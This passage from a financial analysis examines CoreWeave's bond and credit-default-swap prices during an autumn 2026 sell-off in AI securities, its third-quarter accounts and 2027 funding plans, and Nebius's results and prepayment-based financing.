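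New money from shareholders also looked harder to raise, which matters to bondholders because that money keeps a company going when it can no longer borrow. Burns (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that Firmus, an Australian neocloud backed by Nvidia, began marketing its first public share sale on 6 October and shelved it within three days because too few investors were interested. Burns dates the start of the worldwide sell-off in AI securities to 7 October. By 14 October, an index of semiconductor shares had fallen for six sessions in a row.

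Well over half of the rise in CoreWeave's swap fee since June had happened by Monday 12 October. The inflation figure may have set off Wednesday's selling, but investors had been losing confidence for months.

### How a bond price becomes a yield

Someone who bought the 2032 bond at the end of November paid $75 for $100 of face value. They would receive $9.625 of interest a year, in two instalments, and $100 in July 2032, a little over five and a half years after buying.

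The interest alone is a return of 9.625 / 75, or 12.8% a year. The buyer also gains $25 when CoreWeave repays the bond, but has to wait for it, and $25 in 2032 is worth a good deal less than $25 now. The yield takes account of the wait. It is the single annual rate y at which all the future payments, each reduced for the time until it arrives, add up to today's price:

Price = Σ 4.8125 / (1 + y/2)^(2t) + 100 / (1 + y/2)^(2T)

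Here 4.8125 is each half-yearly interest payment, t is the number of years until that payment and T is the number of years until July 2032. (A buyer also compensates the seller for interest earned since the last payment. Traders quote prices without it, and the figures below leave it out.)

The equation can't easily be rearranged to solve for y, so a computer tries different rates until the two sides match. At 10% the payments would be worth about $98, more than the $75 price, and at 20% only $66. At 16.6% the interest is worth about $34 and the final $100 about $41, which add up to $75, so the bond's yield is roughly 16.6%.

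The same method gives a yield of 15.7% at the bond's 20 October price of 77.5 cents, matching the yield Burns reported. Near these prices, each percentage-point rise in the yield lowers the price by about three cents. A 0.1-point change in Treasury yields, such as the fall between Wednesday morning's peak and the afternoon, would by itself move the bond's price by about a third of a cent.

If CoreWeave had to pay 16.6% on a new $1 billion bond, the interest would be $166 million a year, compared with about $96 million at June's rate.

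### From a swap fee to the odds of default

Suppose the chance that CoreWeave defaults is the same in every year it survives, and call it h. After a default, lenders recover a fraction R of what they are owed, so a seller of insurance expects to pay out h × (1 − R) a year for each dollar insured. If the yearly fee s exactly covers that loss, then h = s / (1 − R). The chance of at least one default within T years is then

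P = 1 − exp(−sT / (1 − R))

At 1,000 basis points, s is 0.10. Over five years, if lenders recover 40%, the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.5 / 0.6), or about 57%. If they recover 50%, it gives about 63%, the figure Reuters reported.

Traders commonly assume a 40% recovery on unsecured debt. Reuters' number is consistent with a 50% recovery, or with a swap fee closer to 1,200 basis points if the recovery is 40%. Nobody knows how much CoreWeave's unsecured lenders would recover, because that depends on how much value is left in the chips and contracts after the secured lenders take their share.

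The recovery assumption also matters when comparing dates. The swap fee reached a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November, which Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, translated into a 68% chance of default. That figure fits a recovery of a little over 40%. With the same recovery assumption on both dates, the chance of default rose by about ten percentage points, rather than the five between Reuters' 63% and Prior's 68%.

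| Date in 2026 | Yearly fee (basis points) | Odds if lenders recover 20% | Odds if they recover 40% | Odds if they recover 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 | 29% | 37% | 42% |
| 12 October | 881 | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| 15 October (Reuters) | 1,000 | 46% | 57% | 63% |
| 15 October (Axios) | 1,100 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 25 November | 1,314 | 56% | 67% | 73% |

At a given market fee, assuming a lower recovery implies lower odds of default, because the seller loses more on each default and fewer defaults are needed to justify the fee.

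Even with the right recovery rate, the formula would overstate the chance of default, because it treats the whole fee as payment for expected losses. Sellers also charge a margin for risk, because CoreWeave would most likely default when other AI investments were collapsing too, and sellers could lose money on all of them at once. If that margin were half of a 1,000-point fee, the odds of default at a 40% recovery would be 34% instead of 57%. The half is only an illustration, since the true margin can't be observed.

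Heavy demand for insurance can also raise the fee. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported on 15 October that investors were buying up swaps on CoreWeave and on Oracle, a software and cloud company. The cost of insuring US technology debt overall reached record levels around then, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. Some buyers may have thought default likely, and others may have owned a lot of AI debt and wanted to reduce their risk, but the price doesn't show why they bought.

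The bond and swap prices were consistent with each other. Someone who bought the 2031 notes at a 16% yield on 15 October and insured them with swaps for 10% or 11% a year would have kept about 5% or 6%, close to the return on a Treasury. These prices help show how worried lenders were and when they became more worried, but they are a poor basis for saying that CoreWeave would more likely than not go bust.

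### The secured loans barely moved

CoreWeave's secured lenders were much calmer. On 22 October dealers quoted a $2.6 billion loan due in September 2031 at around 98 cents on the dollar, down about three cents since the start of the month. A $3.1 billion loan was at about 99 cents, as was an investment-grade $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, which had fallen about one cent.

This steadiness is partly mechanical. Most of this borrowing carries a floating interest rate, so lenders don't lose out when market rates rise. Loans also trade less often than bonds, and their quoted prices can lag behind events. But a floating rate doesn't protect lenders if the borrower stops paying. Lenders who quote a loan at 98 or 99 cents on the dollar while the same company's unsecured bonds trade below 80 must expect the collateral to cover nearly all of what they are owed.

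If lenders in October had expected the customers behind these loans to stop paying, the loans should have fallen much further, so their prices are evidence against the simplest version of the weak-demand explanation. Investors worried mainly about the parent company's unsecured debt. A future glut of computing power could still have been one reason, because falling rents would reduce what was left for the parent long before they threatened the secured lenders.

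### Intrator's reply

On Wednesday, as the shares fell, chief executive Michael Intrator wrote to CoreWeave's staff that anyone building a new type of technology company would see periods when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". He said he was confident in the business model. The company told MarketWatch that its backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations".

Goldman Sachs made a similar case when it upgraded the shares the following Monday. Its analysts thought investors were overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimating what its computing assets would earn. The 2031 notes recovered to about 83 cents that day, but the shares slipped 0.4% while the Nasdaq Composite gained about 1%.

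The company's statement was about its existing debts, and the price of the secured loans suggests many lenders agreed with it. Craig Manchuck, a bond manager at Osterweis Capital Management, described a different worry to MarketWatch, that CoreWeave might have borrowed too much too quickly and become unable to raise the money its plans required. A large backlog does not remove that risk, because CoreWeave has to build the data centres before it can collect most of the revenue.

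George Schultze, who invests in the debt of troubled companies, told Burns that CoreWeave would need to raise money from shareholders if lenders kept demanding 15% or more. He called the company "'Exhibit One' for overleveraged balance sheets", though he admitted he was no expert on neoclouds. Luke Yang, a Morningstar analyst, reached a similar conclusion. He said CoreWeave had borrowed heavily because debt was cheaper than issuing shares, but debt had become so expensive that it now made sense to sell shares or convertible bonds.

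A convertible bond lets its holder exchange it for shares, so the company can pay less interest. CoreWeave had sold $4.2 billion of them at 2.875% in September, weeks before the rout. That gave it some cash, but the next sale would dilute existing shareholders more, because after a 25% drop in the share price a company has to issue a third more shares to raise the same amount. This helps to explain why trouble in the bond market hurt the shares so much, even though CoreWeave's existing interest payments had not changed.

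### New lows, then new funds

The bounce lasted a day. On Tuesday 20 October Elice Group, often called South Korea's CoreWeave, lost more than 32% on its first day of trading, although investors had applied for almost 400 times the shares on offer. Elice had priced its shares on 6 October, just before the global sell-off began. On Monday, Microsoft had cancelled a data-centre deal in Britain, which cast doubt on the neocloud Nscale's plans to sell shares. CoreWeave's 2031 notes fell to 79.25 cents and its 2032 notes to 77.5.

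A portfolio manager who held a lot of AI bonds told Burns that a few weeks earlier such small events overseas "wouldn't have meant much". Neither event changed CoreWeave's contracts or its ability to pay, but both were new signs that other neoclouds could not easily raise money from shareholders, which was how Schultze and Yang expected CoreWeave to raise it.

Two investment firms were seeking to launch exchange-traded funds that would let retail investors bet on fears of defaults at AI companies, Bloomberg reported on 12 November 2026 in *AI Debt Blowups Become Fodder for ETFs Aimed at Retail Investors*. Default swaps trade mainly between banks and large investors, so most individuals cannot buy them directly.

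A fund that insured an amount equal to its whole value against a CoreWeave default at October's price would pay about 10% of that amount for each year without a default. If CoreWeave defaulted and lenders recovered 40%, the fund would collect the other 60%. The fund could also profit without a default, because existing insurance becomes more valuable when the fee for new insurance rises. Protection bought at 1,000 basis points in mid-October would have shown a profit in late November, when the fee was 1,314.

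Other firms had filed for funds that would instead own AI debt. CFi.CN's *AI债券ETF崛起* (2026) describes proposals from BondBloxx, Allspring and Bitwise for actively managed funds that could include junk bonds, and one from ProShares limited to investment-grade bonds issued by hyperscalers. The ProShares fund could not hold CoreWeave's unsecured notes, but the others might. James Seyffart of Bloomberg Intelligence warned that the funds had similar names but very different holdings and risks. Stephen Coltman of 21Shares thought AI risk looked better priced in the debt market than in shares, but noted that bond trading can freeze in a crisis and force sellers to accept a discount.

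Some small investors were already exposed to CoreWeave's unsecured bonds through an index-tracking fund run by F/m Investments. John Han, a portfolio manager at F/m, told Reuters in October that the firm was reassessing its AI infrastructure holdings.

### The bonds at the end of November

Scott (2026) reported in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18% But Bond Market Tells A Different Story* that CoreWeave's shares jumped 18% after its third-quarter results, while the bond market gave a contradictory signal. Both reactions can be rational. If rapid growth pays off, shareholders keep the gains and lenders receive only the promised interest, but lenders share the losses if it fails.

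The swap fee reached a record on 25 November, two days after the Nasdaq 100 had rebounded by more than 6%. Prior noted that well-known investors were adding to their bets on CoreWeave at the time. Yet at the start of December the company's 2032 bond was at about 75 cents, 2.5 cents below its 20 October low, and its yield was nearly a percentage point higher than on that day.

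## CoreWeave's accounts and its plan to pay for 2027

CoreWeave published its third-quarter results on 10 November 2026, about a month after lenders began demanding 15% or more on its unsecured bonds. Revenue for July to September was $3.661 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected $3.55 billion, as Dina reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). CoreWeave raised its full-year revenue forecast from between $12.4 billion and $13.2 billion to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion, but its quarterly loss grew to $709 million from $110 million a year earlier.

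### Why the loss grew

CoreWeave's revenue and net interest expense both grew to 2.7 times their levels of a year earlier, with net interest expense rising from $310 million to $846 million. Adjusted operating income, which is profit before interest and tax with share-based pay left out, grew much more slowly, from roughly $217 million to $379 million. That increase of about $160 million was far smaller than the $536 million rise in net interest expense.

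In its quarterly filing, CoreWeave attributed the increase in interest mainly to the amount it had borrowed, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*. The quarter ended on 30 September, so October's bond yields did not contribute to the increase.

The comparison with the previous quarter is more favorable. In the second quarter, CoreWeave lost $626 million after $640 million of net interest (Fortune, 2026). In the third, it turned an operating loss into an operating profit of $207 million, which roughly offset a $206 million increase in interest. The net loss still widened because tax and other items reduced the second quarter's loss and added to the third's.

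Higher rents contributed a lot to CoreWeave's revenue growth. Revenue rose 42% from the second quarter, while the power running its machines grew by only about 13%, to 1.7 gigawatts. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that prices rose by about another 10% later in the quarter, after July's 25% increase. Older chips rented for 30% to 50% more than in the spring. Those increases can't have reached customers with fixed long-term prices, so some of the growth must have had other sources, such as machines that started up late in the spring and then earned a full quarter's rent.

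CoreWeave credited short-term contracts with improving its profit margin but did not disclose how much revenue they bring in. Global Data Center Hub calls part of the improvement "scarcity pricing" and points out that CoreWeave raised its revenue and profit forecasts without raising its year-end target for active power. If the unsold servers that The Information reported at the end of November turned out to be the start of a glut, CoreWeave's income from short-term contracts would fall first.

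For now, CoreWeave's adjusted operating income is catching up with its interest expense. The company raised its forecast of adjusted operating income for the year to between $1.275 billion and $1.375 billion. Analysts had expected $1.07 billion, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). The new forecast implies about $800 million in the fourth quarter, when CoreWeave expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion. Interest would then exceed adjusted operating income by about $300 million, down from $467 million in the third quarter.

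### Interest and the cost of the chips

The interest looks heavier when the measure of earnings counts the declining value of the chips. Adjusted EBITDA, a popular measure, leaves this out because it is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. CoreWeave reported adjusted EBITDA of $1.51 billion for the second quarter, but its adjusted operating income, which is measured after depreciation, was $128 million. The difference of nearly $1.4 billion is mostly depreciation, and it equals more than half of that quarter's revenue.

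If depreciation had stayed the same in the third quarter, adjusted EBITDA would have been about $1.76 billion. It was probably higher, since CoreWeave had more machines running.

| Third-quarter measure | Amount | Interest as a share of it | Counts chip depreciation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | 23% | No |
| Operating cash flow, before interest | about $2.8 billion | 30% | No |
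| Adjusted EBITDA (estimate) | at least $1.76 billion | 48% or less | No |
| Adjusted operating income | $379 million | 223% | Yes |
| Operating income | $207 million | 409% | Yes |

Adjusted EBITDA is a reasonable guide to whether CoreWeave can pay this quarter's interest, and by that measure the company can. But its chips wear out or become obsolete, and if it can't also replace them, its business will slowly shrink. Adjusted operating income is a better guide to whether CoreWeave can do both, and it is not yet high enough.

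Even adjusted operating income depends on CoreWeave's assumption that its chips last six years. If it assumed four years, as Nebius does, depreciation on the same chips would be 50% higher. That could add as much as $700 million a quarter to its costs and turn the $379 million profit into a loss of around $300 million.

CoreWeave's operating cash flow after interest was $1.975 billion, but that included a $2.127 billion increase in money customers had paid for computing they had not yet received. Global Data Center Hub emphasizes this increase. But a $1.741 billion rise in unpaid customer bills since the end of June reduced cash flow. Excluding both items gives about $1.6 billion, a fairer estimate of the cash the business generated.

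That is small compared with the $9.4 billion in cash that CoreWeave spent on equipment during the quarter, which exceeded its operating cash flow by $7.5 billion. The shortfall was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $5.7 billion in the second. CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026. It raised the lower end from $35 billion because it plans to deliver some capacity early.

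### Who has lent to CoreWeave

CoreWeave reported debt of $35.6 billion as of 30 June, and in October Reuters put the figure at $50 billion. Most of the difference is new borrowing. The company's debt grew by $11.3 billion in three months, to $46.9 billion on 30 September, and at that pace would have reached nearly $49 billion by mid-October. Reuters could not have used the September balance sheet, which CoreWeave had not yet published, and may have counted loans that the company had arranged but not fully drawn.

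CoreWeave often borrows through delayed-draw loans, in which lenders commit the whole sum at the start and the company takes it in stages as it buys machines. Its debt can therefore jump in a quarter when it announces few new deals. The loan and convertible notes it announced for the third quarter totaled $6.8 billion, much less than the increase in its debt.

The table shows the original amounts of some of CoreWeave's main loans. The company may have since repaid part of them or may not yet have drawn all of them.

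| Borrowing | Original size | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Loan for OpenAI's computing, 2025 | $2.6 billion | Secured |
| Investment-grade loan, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Secured |
| Publicly syndicated loan, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Secured |
| Loan for shorter contracts, third quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | Secured |
| 9.75% notes due October 2031 | $2.75 billion | Unsecured |
| 9.625% notes due July 2032 | $1.25 billion | Unsecured |
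| 2.875% convertible notes, September 2026 | $4.2 billion | Unsecured, exchangeable for shares |

CoreWeave borrowed the first $2.6 billion to buy equipment for its services to OpenAI. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes the May loan as the first of its kind that banks sold to a wide range of investors, who could then trade it. The loan for shorter contracts is probably the one due in September 2031 that still traded near face value in October.

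In the spring CoreWeave had no trouble selling unsecured debt either. It enlarged its April sale of 9.75% notes by $500 million while it was still marketing them, and a week later arranged to sell another $1 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the law firm that advised it. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* puts the unsecured and convertible debt it had raised at more than $10 billion, including its first bond for the international market. With September's convertible notes, the total was more than $14 billion, about 30% of what it owed at the end of that month.

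Secured lenders have more protection than the table shows. Of the $46.9 billion, $41.6 billion is recourse debt, which means the lender can pursue CoreWeave as well as any assets it pledged. Unsecured bonds are always recourse debt, but they can't account for all $41.6 billion, so many of the secured loans must have recourse too. If the chips securing one of these loans were worth less than the loan, the lender could claim the shortfall from the parent company, in competition with the unsecured bondholders.

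### What 16% would cost

Suppose CoreWeave had to refinance $10 billion at 16%, having paid 9.6%, roughly the rate on its June bond. The extra interest each year would be

$10 billion × (0.16 − 0.096) = $640 million

That is nearly half of the adjusted operating income that CoreWeave expects for the whole of 2026.

CoreWeave's 9.75% and 9.625% notes don't fall due until 2031 and 2032, so it does not face that bill soon. High yields mainly hurt its expansion, because a new chip that returns 10% or 12% a year on its cost is worth buying with money borrowed at 7% but not at 16%.

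The interest bill will grow anyway. CoreWeave's debt cost 7.9% a year on average, according to Global Data Center Hub. At that rate, the interest it expects for the fourth quarter would mean average debt of $53 billion to $58 billion. CoreWeave clearly expects to keep borrowing, though some of the rise in interest may be an accounting effect. Companies can add interest to the recorded cost of a site during construction and count it as an expense only once the site is running.

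### The plan for 2027

In response, management planned to avoid the most expensive debt market. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, told analysts that CoreWeave did not intend to issue more parent-level unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". Chief executive Michael Intrator said most of the money for 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, with a "limited amount" from outside sources, Wheatley reports.

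The promise still allows some new parent-level debt, which Agrawal projected would total less than $5 billion through 2027. CoreWeave could borrow that money against its assets or sell unsecured bonds if yields fell, and Agrawal may not have meant to rule out convertible notes.

CoreWeave also planned another loan backed by customer contracts and expected the loan to be rated investment grade. The yield discussed in early talks was 7% to 7.5%, according to Bloomberg reporting that Dina cites. Lenders were therefore still willing to finance particular contracts at less than half the rate they wanted for lending to CoreWeave as a whole. Existing bondholders would benefit from the lower interest bill, but each new secured loan gives other lenders first claim on more of the company's chips and contracts.

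CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after the results. Borrowing that much at 7.9% would cost about $710 million a year, so the prepayments save CoreWeave a large sum unless customers negotiated lower rents in return. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) notes that the money does not count as debt. But CoreWeave still has to provide the computing that customers have paid for, worth $1.8 billion a year if it delivers evenly over five years.

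More than $3 billion of the money relates to machines already running. CoreWeave can use it to build something else, but it is in effect collecting future rent early, which it can do only once for each contract.

If CoreWeave's 2027 spending only matched the $38 billion midpoint of this year's range, "most" would mean more than $19 billion from customers and hardware partners. Unless suppliers contributed a great deal, customers would have to make two or three more rounds of payments like this $9 billion one. Operating cash flow would add $6.4 billion over the year if it stayed at $1.6 billion a quarter, and secured loans could plausibly cover the rest.

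Selling shares would not help much. CoreWeave set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares, about 6% of the existing total. Selling all of them would raise $2 billion at a mid-November price of $56.60, and $1.4 billion at $40.

### If a data centre opens late

CoreWeave faced a data centre delay in autumn 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer agreed to later delivery and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. It still had to cut its forecast for the year, and its planned capital spending for 2025 fell from as much as $23 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion.

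That customer had good reason to be patient, because spare capacity was scarce. In a glut, a customer might cancel and rent more cheaply elsewhere, if its contract allowed. It might also hold back a prepayment until the building was ready, though CoreWeave would need the money to finish it.

At roughly IREN's costs and prices, servers for 100 megawatts would cost about $2.9 billion, and a customer would rent them for three years at $20 million a megawatt a year. If the customer prepaid half the server cost and CoreWeave borrowed the other half at 7.25%, a three-month delay after the servers arrived would add only about $26 million of interest but postpone $500 million of revenue. CoreWeave could probably manage this at one site, but delays at several would leave it short of the cash it was counting on for the next sites.

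At the end of September, CoreWeave had 1.7 gigawatts of power running out of more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract. More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub thinks grid connections and permits, which CoreWeave doesn't control, will be the hard part in India and Indonesia.

### If a customer stops paying

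The same 100 megawatts illustrate the effect of a customer default. If CoreWeave credits the prepayment evenly against the rent, it receives about $1.5 billion in cash a year. Of that, about $555 million goes to repaying the loan over three years, and perhaps another $350 million to electricity, staff and the building.

Suppose the customer fails soon after the site opens, and CoreWeave keeps the prepayment and finds a new tenant at $12 million a megawatt, 40% less than before. It would still collect $1.2 billion a year, enough to pay the lender and cover the other costs. The site would lose money if the rent fell below about $9 million a megawatt. Without the prepayment, CoreWeave would have had to borrow the whole $2.9 billion, and a rent of $12 million a megawatt would not have covered its payments.

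Large prepayments therefore make a default much easier to survive. The plan is weaker if CoreWeave has to wait months for a new tenant, or if the contract or a bankruptcy court requires it to return some of the money. A large AI company is also most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and rents would probably be falling then.

CoreWeave has only a few very large customers. On an earnings call in November 2025, it said none accounted for more than about 35% of its backlog. If one customer held that share a year later, it would be committed to pay about $46 billion, roughly as much as CoreWeave's total debt. If a customer that size failed, many sites would empty at once, and CoreWeave would struggle to find new tenants for all of them without lowering rents.

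### What the backlog is worth

CoreWeave's backlog reached about $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from $104 billion three months earlier. EconoTimes notes that this figure includes estimated future revenue as well as firm commitments.

CoreWeave will collect most of its backlog over several years, and has already received and spent some of it as prepayments. It must also pay for the computing before it makes any profit on the backlog. It had 2.9 gigawatts of power under contract but not yet running, and filling that capacity with servers would cost roughly $84 billion at IREN's prices. If the 2.9 gigawatts covers all the power a site draws, including cooling, the cost would be nearer $53 billion. Those estimates exclude interest, electricity and rent on buildings. CoreWeave may not need all of that capacity for its current customer contracts.

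Supporters still have a good argument that demand will last. Allowing for the revenue CoreWeave earned in the meantime, customers signed up for about $32 billion of new computing between July and September. Many of them probably committed for years at prices that had just risen sharply, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to need less computing soon. The prepayments are even stronger evidence, because a customer that has already paid billions of dollars would find it costly to back out.

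But customers signed all of these contracts before the October rout and the first reports of unsold servers. A backlog is also slow to reflect a fall in demand, because existing contracts stay in it after new customers stop coming. The fourth-quarter figure will be a better test of demand.

The accounts and the backlog point more to worry about the cost of the expansion than to weak demand as the cause of October's fall. Dina quotes one analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" even as its revenue beat the forecasts.

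### The shares recover for a week

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October. They rose more than 7% in after-hours trading on 10 November, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026), and went on to gain 18%. Prior credited CoreWeave's results with lifting the Nasdaq 1.6% the next day. By about 13 November the shares were at $56.60, according to InTickers' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Stock Analysis*.

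At that price CoreWeave's shares were worth roughly $32 billion in total, and the company had $46.9 billion of debt. A rise of only 6% or 7% in the value of the whole business was therefore enough to raise the share price by 18%.

The recovery lasted little more than a week. On 20 November CoreWeave's shares traded below $40, at least 29% lower than a week earlier, although the company had not changed its forecasts. On 27 November they rose nearly 8% before the market opened, then lost the gain and fell more than 2%, EconoTimes reported.

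## Nebius: fast growth and a 31% fall in three days

Nebius, the largest holding in Roundhill's fund at launch, split from the Russian internet company Yandex in 2024. It is based in Amsterdam, and Arkady Volozh runs it. Nvidia owns 9.3% of the company, according to The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius, Sending Shares Higher* (2026). TechInformed reported that in 2025 Nebius signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion and one with Meta worth about $3 billion. Meta has since signed a much larger one. Three customers together bring in nearly 60% of Nebius's revenue, according to Sirois's *What to Understand Before Buying Nebius* (2026).

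Nebius (2026) published its unaudited third-quarter results on 12 November, two days after CoreWeave reported results that sent its own shares up. Revenue was $980.8 million, up 571% from a year earlier, and the net loss shrank from $119.6 million to $37.5 million. But Nebius also said its 2026 revenue would be at the low end of its forecast of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion, because outside landlords were finishing data centres late. It raised its planned capital spending for the year to about $27 billion, from an earlier range of $20 billion to $25 billion. Its shares fell 30.7% over the next three trading days.

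### The $325 million from a partner

About $325 million of the quarter's revenue will not recur. *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* (Phillips, 2026) attributes it to "a new partner arrangement", which could describe an equipment sale as well as a one-off fee. The money must have come through the AI cloud business, because that business brought in $974 million of the quarter's $981 million in revenue (第一财经, *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%*, 2026).

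| Third-quarter revenue | As reported | Without the partner's money |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $980.8 million | about $656 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 571% | 349% |
| Growth from the second quarter | 68% | 13% |
| Against analysts' average forecast of $907.5 million | 8% above | 28% below |

Excluding the partner's money changes the quarterly growth rate most. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* reports revenue of $1.96 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $397 million in the first quarter. Revenue grew 47% to $582.3 million in the second quarter, but without the partner's money it grew 13% in the third.

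It is unclear whether analysts had counted on the partner's money. 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives their average forecast. An analyst who didn't know about the deal and assumed another quarter of 47% growth would have forecast about $850 million, fairly close to that average. The forecasts may well have left the deal out, in which case Nebius's ordinary business fell far short of them.

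The 13% may be too harsh, though. At the end of June the cloud business had annual recurring revenue of $3.0 billion, according to ServerNews' *Неооблако Nebius Аркадия Воложа увеличило выручку на 454 %* (2026). At that pace it would have earned $750 million in the third quarter without adding any chips, but excluding the partner's money it earned about $649 million. One possible explanation is that the partner took over some capacity and paid upfront for what Nebius would otherwise have billed monthly. Part of the $325 million would then have replaced ordinary revenue. Another is that June was an unusually good month.

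Nebius reported an operating profit of $50.4 million. If it made a profit of more than about 16% on the partner's money, the rest of the business ran at an operating loss. Interest cost $112.5 million, and Nebius spent another $49.5 million to get holders of its convertible notes to exchange them for shares. Other income offset part of these costs, leaving the $37.5 million loss.

Nebius made a net profit of $393.3 million in the first nine months of the year, but that included a $780.6 million gain from revaluing its stakes in other companies. Without the gain, it would have lost about $387 million.

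### Paying for 2027

Nebius plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027 and expects revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion. Phillips points out that this is more than three dollars of spending for each dollar of revenue.

The comparison makes the plan look worse than it is, because much of what Nebius buys in 2027 will earn rent only in later years. Nebius estimates that its recent one- to three-year contracts bring in revenue equal to their cost within 19 months. Its third-quarter contracts were priced at a little over $25 million a megawatt per year, which implies a cost of about $40 million a megawatt. At that cost, the 2027 budget would pay for 1,000 to 1,100 megawatts, which could bring in $25 billion to $28 billion a year once fully rented, if prices held.

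Nebius still has to raise the money first. It expects customer prepayments to rise from about $10 billion in 2026 to between $17 billion and $20 billion in 2027. 金融界 reports that prepayments, together with debt secured on contracts with investment-grade customers, should cover 75% to 85% of the year's capital spending. The table shows what that would require.

| Source of money for 2027 | Middle case | Possible range |
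|---|---|---|
| Customers' prepayments | $18.5 billion | $17 billion to $20 billion |
| Asset-backed debt | $15.5 billion | $10.0 billion to $21.3 billion |
| Still to be found | $8.5 billion | $6.0 billion to $11.3 billion |
| Capital spending | $42.5 billion | $40 billion to $45 billion |

In the middle case, Nebius would more than double its long-term debt, which was $14.0 billion at the end of September. It has been paying a little over 3% a year in interest on that debt, which is low for a neocloud, probably because much of the debt is convertible. New asset-backed debt would cost more. At 7.25%, the middle of the range CoreWeave was discussing for a similar loan, borrowing $15.5 billion would add about $1.1 billion a year to the roughly $450 million of annual interest Nebius was already paying.

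*+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, describes the plan differently and includes Nebius's own cash in the 75% to 85% (ServerNews, 2026). If that is right, Nebius can't also use that cash to fill the remaining gap.

Those savings may not last until 2027 anyway. Nebius had $7.43 billion of cash on 30 September and had spent $15.43 billion of the year's $27 billion, which left about $11.6 billion to spend in the last three months. Its balance of customer prepayments for future computing had already grown by $7.83 billion, and only about $2 billion more was likely to arrive by the end of December. Nebius therefore had to borrow several billion dollars before the year ended or start 2027 with almost no cash.

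Nebius could also sell shares, but since the fall it would have to issue many more of them to raise the same amount. Its loss per share implies that it has roughly 290 million shares. Raising $8.5 billion would have increased that number by about 10% at June's peak price, but would increase it by about 27% at the price on 16 November.

Nebius aims to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027. The target is based on a five-year lifespan for its computing equipment, though Bizety had listed the lifespan as four years. The extra year cuts the yearly depreciation charge by a fifth, which makes the target easier to reach.

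### How prepayments can exceed 100%

Volozh told shareholders that prepayments on new contracts covered more than 100% of the related capital spending. According to ServerNews, the figure applies only to third-quarter contracts that met certain criteria, so it does not show that Nebius can do without lenders.

| Terms of new contracts | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price per megawatt | $20 million to $25 million | more than $25 million |
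| Prepayment as a share of related capital spending | 50% to 60% | more than 100% |
| Months of revenue needed to match the cost | 22 | 19 |

The second-quarter prices come from 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026), an account of the August earnings call.

A customer that signs a three-year contract for 100 megawatts at $25 million a megawatt a year would owe $7.5 billion in total. The capacity would cost Nebius about $4 billion. A 100% prepayment covers that cost, so the customer would pay more than half of the contract's value before using most of the computing, and Nebius could build the whole site without a loan. Nebius would collect the other $3.5 billion over the three years and use it to pay for electricity, staff and the building.

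If all of 2027's prepayments came on such terms, the $17 billion to $20 billion would cover at most that much capital spending, and Nebius would still have to spend another $20 billion to $28 billion. Some of that is for customers who signed earlier and agreed to pay less in advance, and some is probably for land, power and machines that nobody has reserved yet. Banks will lend against contracts with Microsoft and Meta because their credit is so good, so Nebius has less reason to ask them for the full cost up front. A young AI company doesn't have that credit, so it pays in advance instead.

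Nebius may also have signed few contracts in the third quarter. Its backlog rose from $37.5 billion to $38.7 billion between June and September. Even with the revenue it earned over that period added back, new business can't have been much more than $2 billion. Yet 金融界 reports that Nebius had signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of July.

Most of the difference probably came from contracts signed in October and early November, although some contracts may not count towards the backlog yet. If so, customers committed around $10 billion to Nebius while investors were selling neocloud shares and CoreWeave's bonds. That would be better evidence of demand than CoreWeave's backlog figure, which only covers contracts signed by the end of September. The new customers included the software companies Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake, which signed their first multi-year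 contracts with Nebius. A broader customer base would make Nebius less dependent on three large customers.

### Late buildings

Nebius puts some of its machines in data centres that other companies build and own. Several of these were behind schedule, including the later stages of a project in New Jersey, and some of the capacity was delayed until the first half of 2027. The customers' contracts remained in force, according to ServerNews.

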